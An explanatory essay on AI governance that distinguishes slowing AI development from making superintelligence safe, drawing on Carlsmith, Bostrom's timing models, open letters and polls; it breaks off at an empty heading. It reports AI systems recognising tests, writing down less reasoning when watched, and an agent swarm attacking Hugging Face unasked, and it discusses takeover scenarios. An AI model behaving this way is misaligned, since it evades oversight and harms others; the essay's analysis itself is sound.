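# Slowing AI Down and Making Advanced AI Safe: Two Separate Questions

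## What is the difference between slowing AI and making it safe?

The debate over advanced artificial intelligence involves two separate aims, pace control and outcome safety. Pace control is any measure that changes how fast AI capabilities advance, whether by slowing, capping, pausing or banning the work. Outcome safety means that the most advanced AI, once it exists, leaves humanity alive and in charge of its future. Many people want both, and the open letters and essays that call for a slowdown usually give safety as the reason. But a government could halve the speed of AI development without anyone learning how to control the resulting systems. It is also possible in principle for a laboratory to learn this without slowing down.

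Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which nobody has built yet. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. Much of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because a system that behaves well only when observed will pass the same tests as one that always behaves well. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.

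Pace and safety are most closely linked in recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. Google DeepMind's safety policy, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites it, treats models that can accelerate AI progress as a risk because their misuse could lead someone to obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. Even in that description, the harm comes from the models that faster progress leads to, rather than from the speed itself.

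### What a slowdown would slow

To slow AI down, companies could stop building stronger models and keep running the ones they have. People would still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and businesses would still find new uses for them. Many people who hear "slow down AI" picture someone shutting down ChatGPT, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes career advice and podcasts about AI risk. That is a separate decision, which would take away a service people already rely on and might not delay the next model.

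The separation is less clear inside AI companies, where existing models help build their successors. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A rule that kept today's models out of AI research would therefore slow the development of more advanced models without taking anything away from customers.

The current pace of frontier AI progress can be roughly measured. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its September 2026 analysis found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Models without that feature had improved by 6 points a year.

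Scores on this scale have meaning only relative to each other. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a year of progress at the current rate of 14 points covers about seven tenths of the distance between them. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that relation still holds, the time horizon grows about sevenfold every year. The relation may well not hold exactly, so this is only a rough indication of the speed of progress.

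The commentator Zvi's *AI #195* reported that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. If only one of the two companies paused, the frontier would keep moving. Zvi's *AI #197* describes another measure that OpenAI has proposed to help pace the frontier, the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly they predict text. With measures like these, people could tell whether pace control was working. If the slope of Epoch's index fell from 14 back to 6 after an international agreement, development would have slowed, but the chart would not show whether people had become any better at controlling the most capable systems.

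### Three factors, only one of them about pace

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, gives a simple model of how speed and safety fit together, based on three "security factors". *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast the level of risk from a given sort of AI development. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer AI development and hold it back when safety requires it.

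In the model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier within the range. Safety progress widens the range, such as through better control over an AI's motivations or defences that leave a rogue system with fewer options. Risk evaluation locates the frontier and the edge of the range, using tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and structured arguments that a system is safe. Restraint stops the frontier from crossing that edge. It can come from a single cautious company, limits on computing power or money, agreements between rivals, or governments that enforce rules.

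Carlsmith compares this to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of toxic slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers can melt the slime safely with a heat-lamp, but it is hard to see with their weak flashlight. The slime stands for loss of control, the heat-lamp for safety progress and the flashlight for risk evaluation. Restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until they have melted the slime ahead, but standing still does not melt it.

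Let *C* be the capability frontier, *S* the upper edge of the safety range and *L* the level of capability at which a system counts as superintelligent. Safe development requires *C* ≤ *S* at every moment, so *S* must be at least *L* when *C* reaches *L*. Pace control changes when *C* reaches *L* by changing the speed of *C*. Whether *S* has reached *L* by then depends on the research and defences that raise *S*. If *S* stays fixed below *L*, halving the speed of *C* doubles the time until *C* reaches *L* but doesn't reduce the danger at that point.

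Safety progress does not slow AI development. It might even speed it up, since on Carlsmith's account it makes a given level of capability easier to reach safely. Risk evaluation changes neither the speed of the frontier nor the width of the range until somebody acts on the findings. Restraint is the only factor that acts on pace directly, though Carlsmith points out that it can also steer development. He gives the example of Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up on systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead.

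Carlsmith (2026) writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that "Safety progress takes time." Restraint provides that time. To build superintelligence safely, developers have to make enough safety progress to bring it within the safety range. Until then, they have to refrain from unsafe steps, which requires judging the risks accurately.

Accurate judgement is currently a weakness. 80,000 Hours reports that when researchers tested OpenAI's Astra before its release, the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading. A developer with results like these does not know where its safety range ends, and training more slowly would not by itself reveal this.

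Carlsmith calls the model a toy and lists several complications it leaves out. Capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of probability, with no sharp line between safe and unsafe. There are also many developers, each with its own frontier and safety range. The two questions remain separate despite these complications, but having many developers makes restraint harder, because one developer's caution does not bind the others and a limit on pace has to hold for every developer that could reach the dangerous level.

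### Slow or fast, safe or unsafe

AI development can be fast or slow and can turn out well or badly, and people who work on the subject have described something close to each of the four combinations. Two of the descriptions come from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes a race that AI-driven research keeps accelerating. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the race ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

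AI Futures Project's sequel, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and researchers use the decade for alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who speaks for the plan, as wanting development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year."

Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* describes a fast route to a good outcome that depends on two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems drive further progress in capabilities. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely help make the next ones safe. If the safety loop outpaces the capability loop, frontier capabilities can advance quickly and still stay within the safe range. A fast race could also end well by luck if alignment turns out to be easy, since its difficulty depends on technical facts that nobody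 chose.

Slowing AI could still lead to a bad outcome if states halt the training of stronger models but make no provision for alignment research in the meantime, because the race resumes when the halt fails. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could last for decades, because many actors could build AI unsafely, a change of political leadership can take a country out of an agreement, and research on algorithms is hard to police. *A short summary of AI 2040* also expresses reservations about a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S.

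| | Safe in the end | Unsafe in the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | The United States and China verify a slowdown. Researchers spend a decade on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 with people still in charge (*AI 2040*). | States halt frontier training for years but do no alignment research. The treaty collapses after a change of government, and developers build superintelligence with the old methods. |
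| **Fast** | AI systems take over most alignment research and do it well. Superintelligence arrives within a few years, inside the safety range. | AI systems take over capabilities research while alignment lags behind. Humanity dies out or loses power to a few for good (*AI 2027*). |

These scenarios show only that each combination is coherent. They don't show how likely each one is, and hardly anyone in the debate thinks all four are equally likely. Kokotajlo considers loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his reasons are that AI would advance too quickly, that people would have too little experience with such systems, and that nobody could follow the systems' work. Only the first reason is about speed. A slower race would give people more time to study unfamiliar systems, but somebody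 would still have to study them, and a superintelligence's work could be beyond human understanding however slowly AI advanced.

### A test for proposals

The two aims often appear together. To tell which one a proposal serves, it helps to ask whether the proposal, if it worked perfectly and did nothing else, would make the first superintelligence safer to build or only delay it.

80,000 Hours describes a speed limit in which governments cap the computing power that a company may use to train a single model, and raise the cap slowly. If this worked perfectly, superintelligence would come later, but the cap itself would not improve anyone's understanding of alignment. A reliable method for detecting hidden aims in a model would make superintelligence safer to build, though it might not change when it arrives.

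Some proposals include measures of both kinds, so each measure has to be considered separately. *AI 2040* would prohibit rapid, AI-driven leaps in capability, which would slow AI down. It would also require frontier training centres to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, which would speed up safety research. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* summarises the plan as a pause in training frontier models until alignment has made sufficient progress. The only part of that summary that concerns safety is the condition for ending the pause.

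Checkpoints are harder to classify. In the version 80,000 Hours describes, companies may build stronger models until one reaches a dangerous level of capability, and must then prove they can control it before going further. The delay might range from almost nothing, for a company with a proof ready, to years for a company without one. Checkpoints count as "safer" only because we are assuming that they work perfectly, and therefore that the proof of control can be trusted. The tests on Astra failed to provide such a proof.

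Two kinds of proposal fit neither answer. With perfect risk evaluation alone, everyone would know how dangerous the next step was but could still take it. Under a permanent and effective ban, there would be no first superintelligence to make safe. Carlsmith calls this kind of outcome "costly non-failure" because humanity avoids losing control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence.

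Supporters of a pause could object that the words "and did nothing else" are unfair to them, since the whole purpose of a pause is to let other people do something else. They are right about the purpose, but the words are there so that safer systems are credited to the research that produces them, and nobody counts the same gain twice or takes it for granted. An answer of "only later" is no reason to reject a proposal. Carlsmith, who works on alignment and favours serious efforts at restraint, holds that time matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work. But supporters of such a proposal do have to say who will use the time, and for what. Likewise, the inventor of a better alignment method has to explain why a rival in a hurry would stop to apply it.

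## Why are the two questions so often treated as one?

People usually encounter the demand for a slowdown in an open letter or essay that also mentions safety, and a hurried reader can confuse the two. Four such texts stand out since 2023, and they differ a good deal in the pace their signatories want and in how much of each text is about safety.

### What the four texts ask for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the earliest of these proposals in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.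 On safety, the signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared protocols that would make any compliant system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter fixed only the minimum length of the pause, so a laboratory could have waited six months, written no protocols, and still met the minimum demand on pace.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, has no time limit. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done ...", as well as strong public buy-in. They disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), said it was "not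 a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions fit, because the statement would prohibit development for as long as scientists lack that consensus, and it makes safety a condition for lifting the prohibition. Neither description covers public buy-in, which is a separate condition because the public could reject a superintelligence that every expert considered controllable.

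The employees of frontier AI companies who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and stresses this difference between preparing to slow down and doing it. One signatory, OpenAI's Dean Ball, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary.

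The letter has only a few words on safety. The extra time would be used to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that readers may take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' computers, while signatories may mean machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would hold once recursive self-improvement had begun in earnest. Zvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous and thinks it had to be, so that people with very different views of the danger could sign the same text. A coalition like this one gains little by separating the two questions, since its members might agree on only one of them.

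In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting training. One of his reasons was about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Another was about alignment. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He then combined the two reasons, writing that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might, in 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In Carlsmith's terms, the frontier would have advanced while the safety range stayed the same.

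Amodei's plan has three steps, not all of which would slow AI development. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee to check its safety practices and help assess its models' alignment. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit them too. Both companies could do so and still train at full speed, so a headline saying that two rivals had backed the slowdown would report their statements accurately but overstate what they had promised to do.

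### How the word "safety" came to cover both

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) combines the two aims in the phrase "safety slowdown". Senator Bernie Sanders also combined them in a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which Zvi reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Sanders described the employees' request as one for "a safety mechanism—a pause button". In a factory, a pause button is a safety mechanism because a stopped machine cannot hurt anyone. Pausing a training run keeps that model from becoming more dangerous, but it doesn't make people better able to control the model they build after the pause.

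"Safety" can also mean fewer careless accidents. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* points out that some supporters of a slower pace want less sloppy work caused by haste. In one of the summer's hacking incidents, Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation, but an outside contractor had left them connected to the internet. More care would have prevented that, and people tend to take more care when they aren't in a hurry. It is much harder to determine whether a superintelligence would follow its instructions than to check a network connection.

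Many of the people who want advanced AI made safe also want it slowed down, which makes the two questions easier to confuse. OpenAI's head of safety, Google DeepMind's vice president for AI safety and alignment, and Anthropic's research lead for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) all signed the July letter. When safety specialists sign a text about pace, readers will naturally assume that pace is part of their speciality. But the signatories' own comments show that they share a concern and still disagree about what to do. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed but opposes stopping. Ball has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate that would still be much faster than today's.

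A pause is also far easier to verify than alignment. The 2023 signatories asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable", and anyone can check whether six months have passed. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its model Astra was so good at hacking, and used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. Journalists could report how long the pause lasted, but the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

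### What the polls measure

Pollsters mostly ask about speed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center found almost the same share, 63%, in February, with 16% not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said "too quickly".

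None of these answers shows what people fear. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. Perfectly aligned trucks would worry him just as much. Asked separately about control in the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only 64% called the pace too fast, so some people must answer the two questions differently, with at least one adult in seven or so wanting human control to be a priority without objecting to the speed.

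Other polls build the connection into the answer options. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a May 2025 survey that asked whether companies should create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or develop it quickly, even if that leads to mistakes. Of the 2,123 adults surveyed (AURN News, *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*, 2025), 77% chose the slow option and 23% the fast one. Neither option described fast development that goes right or slow development that goes wrong, so the result cannot show whether people think developing AI slowly is what makes it turn out right.

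For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey behind the Statement on Superintelligence, Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. More than a third must therefore have supported both, although development can't be slow and paused at the same time. Many of them were probably expressing general unease and would have agreed to most restrictions offered.

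The survey's best-known figure has a similar problem. Hardin reports that 64% think superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In Bryson Gillette's breakdown, the 64% who are "not bought in" on superhuman AI include 30% who think nobody should ever develop it. No proof of safety would satisfy this group, because they object to superhuman AI itself.

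YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults in mid-September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Few wanted to stop AI completely, but respondents generally preferred to slow it down. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone can hold both views, for instance by hoping that China slows down too, but a politician can easily quote only the one that supports his position. The polls are good evidence that Americans dislike the speed of AI, but poor evidence of what they would accept to slow it down or whether they believe a slowdown would make superintelligence safe.

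### Rivalry and the question of who wins

Amodei brought rivalry into his own essay by promising that pacing would give developers time without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead, and by warning that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger. The replies took up that theme. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America ahead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of fearmongering and malicious competition. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, saw an attempt to uphold "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

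The Chinese objection has some substance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Amodei's plan would include strict limits on AI chip exports, which are meant to slow AI development in other countries. Beijing can reasonably ask why it should see those limits as contributing to its own safety. But in the words these outlets quote, neither Guo nor the *Global Times* addressed whether anyone, Chinese or American, could control the systems both countries are trying to build.

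Smaller firms and their allies made a commercial version of the complaint. Aidan Gomez, the founder of the AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should define safety standards for the entire world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that laboratories that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and he interpreted their appeals to government as requests for protection from competition. Amodei answers that without a waiver from competition law, the authorities could treat a joint slowdown as collusion. Gomez and Sacks raise a real issue about who should write the rules, and a slowdown may do harm by weakening competition. But a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so that person's motive is little evidence about the danger.

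Hindustan Times also describes a viral post on the Chinese platform WeChat, supposedly by an engineer at the AI company DeepSeek. Its author compared a superintelligence in Anthropic's hands to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison and Trump's remark about winning both assume that whoever builds a superintelligence will control it. If the builders lost control, it would matter much less who built it first.

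### The mistakes that follow

Some supporters of a slowdown treat the pause itself as the solution. In his letter, Sanders quotes OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards. By the end, he tells the companies to pause AI development because it is "not too late to avoid disaster", but he no longer mentions the safeguards. His demand includes no conditions for resuming, so the companies could comply and return to the same danger some months later.

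Opponents of a pause make a different mistake when they treat its difficulty as a reason to dismiss the risk. Zvi lists three standard objections to a pause: coordination is too hard, humanity cannot do without the benefits, and AI has too little potential to require one. Only the third is relevant to how large the danger is. Someone who thinks coordination is too hard has ruled out one remedy, so they should be more worried and more interested in other remedies.

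In September, Trump went straight from opposing a slowdown to dismissing other safeguards. He wrote that only China would win from a slowdown, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His argument about China may count against a slowdown that binds America alone. It doesn't count against putting evaluators inside the laboratories or doing alignment research, because the country could do both without losing its lead. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, also doubts a slowdown, but he doesn't go on to reject guardrails. He told TechRadar that calls for a slowdown have little force while both powers have such strong incentives to keep moving. Yet he also compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the consequences became serious enough that the rivals had to start talking about limits.

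The opposite temptation is to let good news about alignment decide how fast to go. OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" when it came out. Even if that was true, the company still had to decide how quickly to build a successor whose behaviour nobody had tested. OpenAI has had some encouraging results with "confessions", a method that rewards a model first for completing a task and then for telling the truth about how it did so. In tests the confessions were overwhelmingly truthful, even where the model had broken the rules. But Astra's tendency to write down less of its reasoning under observation is part of a wider trend, and Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by it. Safety can improve in some ways while getting worse in others, and the speed of development affects how long researchers have to fix what got worse.

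Ball expects things to go extraordinarily well if people show even moderate prudence, yet he signed the July letter. His optimism does not commit him to full speed, because he counts building the means to slow down as part of that prudence. People also have reasons to care about pace that have nothing to do with alignment, such as Theusch's job or the time a society needs to decide how to use the technology.

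### Where joining them is right

People who treat the two questions as one can reply that safety work needs time, so in practice demanding safety and demanding a slowdown amount to the same thing. This is a strong argument. Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi quotes at length, points out that human delays between models have so far given researchers time to probe new abilities, design better tests and develop alignment methods. If AI systems take over the whole research process, he expects a jump as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, compared with every three to six months now. His extrapolation may be far too high, but the argument would still hold at a much slower pace. Even with a new generation every two weeks, outside auditors could hardly finish with one model before the next replaced it.

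Drake Thomas of Anthropic, another signatory, has listed what he would do with slower AI development. His list includes better interpretability, control mechanisms, automated alignment research, and a well-funded system of independent auditors who get plenty of practice. AI might speed up some of this, but auditors have to gain experience on real models and incidents, which takes months or years.

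Extra time doesn't make AI safe by itself, and its value for safety research depends on the models available to study. Amodei thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models offer a great deal to study, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

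He is more convincing about experiments on models than about the 2023 signatories' other requests. They also asked for new regulators, ways to track large stocks of computing power, an auditing system and liability rules, and people could have started on all of these without a more capable model to study. More than three years later, the employees who signed the July letter, Amodei among them, wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI.

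## When does delay lower the final risk, and when does it only postpone it?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer people stay in it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a large asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 unless somebody deflects it. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and people face it once, when they make the move. Creating superintelligence is perhaps the clearest case.

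Delay lowers the final risk, the chance of catastrophe at the moment someone builds superintelligence, only if people use the time to prepare. Similarly, a climber who has to jump a crevasse gains from waiting only if she uses the time to fetch a ladder, and each night on the glacier exposes her to other dangers. Delaying superintelligence prolongs exposure to background risk, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes that exist whether or not anyone builds it. For humanity these causes include pandemics and nuclear war, and for an individual they include old age.

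AI poses both kinds of risk. People can misuse today's models in any year, and that danger would remain if nobody ever built a stronger one, so it counts as background risk. Nuclear war is also a background risk, even though it would be human-made, because it threatens humanity in every year that the arsenals exist. It is therefore going too far to infer, as on the EA Forum, that most of the risk to humanity's survival comes from steps because humans create most of it and the risks humans create tend to be steps.

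### How long waiting pays

Let *r*(*t*) be the final risk if developers build superintelligence after waiting *t* years, and let *b* be the yearly background risk. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the transition, and the chance of both is

(1 − *r*(*t*)) · e^(−*bt*).

The first factor rises as preparation lowers the final risk, while the second falls with every year of waiting. Differentiating shows that it pays to keep waiting as long as

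−*r*′(*t*) > *b*(1 − *r*(*t*)).

The left side is the speed at which the final risk falls, and the right side is the background risk, reduced a little because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if the transition would have failed anyway. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) uses the same trade-off. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

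Suppose, for illustration, that the final risk starts at 20% and that safety work halves it every four years. Further delay then lowers the total risk for about 20 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, but for only about nine years if it is 0.75% a year.

| Years of waiting | Final risk | Chance of coming through, *b* = 0.1% | Chance of coming through, *b* = 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
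| 4 | 10% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
| 8 | 5% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| 12 | 2.5% | 96.3% | 89.1% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 97.4% | 85.5% |
| 40 | 0.02% | 96.1% | 74.1% |

At the start, the final risk falls by about 3.5 percentage points a year, much faster than either background risk accumulates. But this yearly reduction halves every four years, while the background risk added by each year of waiting hardly changes. With the higher background risk, the two are equal once the final risk has fallen to about 4%. Further delay still makes the transition safer, but fewer people, or fewer possible civilisations, survive to reach it. After 40 years the final risk is almost zero, but the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is lower than with no delay.

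If safety work makes no progress, *r*′(*t*) is zero and waiting never improves the chance of coming through, however large the final risk. With the final risk stuck at 20%, a ten-year delay at the higher background risk lowers that chance from 80% to about 74%. Waiting also helps less if the final risk starts low. If it began at 1% and still halved every four years, waiting would keep improving the chance for about three years at the lower background risk and would not improve it at all at the higher one.

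The formula omits the value of the years people live while they wait, and it counts a world that never builds superintelligence as a failure, which opponents of superintelligence would dispute. It also treats every successful transition as equally good, whenever it comes. It holds the background risk constant until the transition and then sets it to zero, though in reality the risk could rise or fall during the wait and some of it would probably remain afterwards. Its most important simplification is to assume one decision-maker who knows the final risk and can stop and start development with no other drawback. In practice, rivals may not stop, nobody knows the final risk, and enforcing a delay can itself do harm.

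### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a more detailed version. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because people who decline to play are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. In this analogy, the disease is a state risk and the operation is a step risk. A patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not for long if the disease is advancing.

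He assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, which he models as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. After a successful transition, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate, and would be 33% if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years.

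Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady proportional rate *k* as safety work advances. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, the launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*k*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the resulting waits for many combinations, including these:

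| Fall in risk per year | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

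The percentages in the left-hand column are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45% in the first year. Waits are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually also when it is very slow, because people would die waiting for small improvements. Waits are long when progress is moderate or the starting risk is extreme.

Bostrom tests these results by changing what people value, and his figures only partly support his conclusion that the basic pattern survives. When he discounts future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. When he also assumes that life after the transition would be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. Where safety progresses by 10% a year or more, the same changes move the best date by less than five years. The advice therefore depends much more on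 people's values when safety progresses slowly.

These figures also assume that someone could launch the system today and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a later model, which separates the years before AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he defines loosely) is technically ready from a deliberate pause between readiness and deployment. Before AGI is ready, researchers can study only its precursors, so he expects moderate safety progress. Once they have the real system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress then slows to its earlier rate for several years before almost stopping. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under these assumptions, the best pause comes late and lasts from some months to a few years, and in many of his scenarios it is better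 to hurry through the earlier period so that the rapid safety progress starts sooner.

Bostrom assumes the burst of progress, and no one has measured it. Hurrying also makes sense only if the developer will be able to stop once it reaches AGI. Bostrom sees the appeal of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that any lead at present is only a few months. A company that hurried towards AGI and then found a rival just behind it would have given up the early safety work without getting the late pause.

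He also adds safety tests, so the best launch date depends on the results. The initial risk is unknown and could be 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and riskier systems are more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue safety work if it keeps failing. The tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the expected outcome if the people in charge act on the results.

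### Why he counts only people alive today

All of these results leave out future generations, because Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective would also consider everyone who might live later. The person-affecting perspective favours speed, as was already clear from his earlier book. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to that book, notes that present people may die before advanced technology can save them. From an impersonal perspective, a death from old age during a delay is still a loss, but it does not end humanity, whereas a failed transition might. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be right from that perspective if they make extinction less likely.

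He says he restricted the analysis because the whole problem is too complicated for one paper, so he examines one part of it and leaves the impersonal analysis for later. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this is the correct stance, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

Some of those readers thought the restriction determined the answer in advance. Jan Kulveit objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of their own years of life leaves out. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Others defended the approach, and one cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when researchers asked them in the most straightforward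 way.

The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead*, calling the paper a case for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, well above the world's median age, so on Bostrom's reckoning he has more to gain from haste than most people, other things being equal. The label fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards AGI, but not his advice to pause before deploying it, and Bostrom says that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. The calculation is most useful for showing how strong the case for haste becomes if only living people count. Even then, waiting several years comes out best for many combinations of risk and progress.

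### Carlsmith's lower background risks

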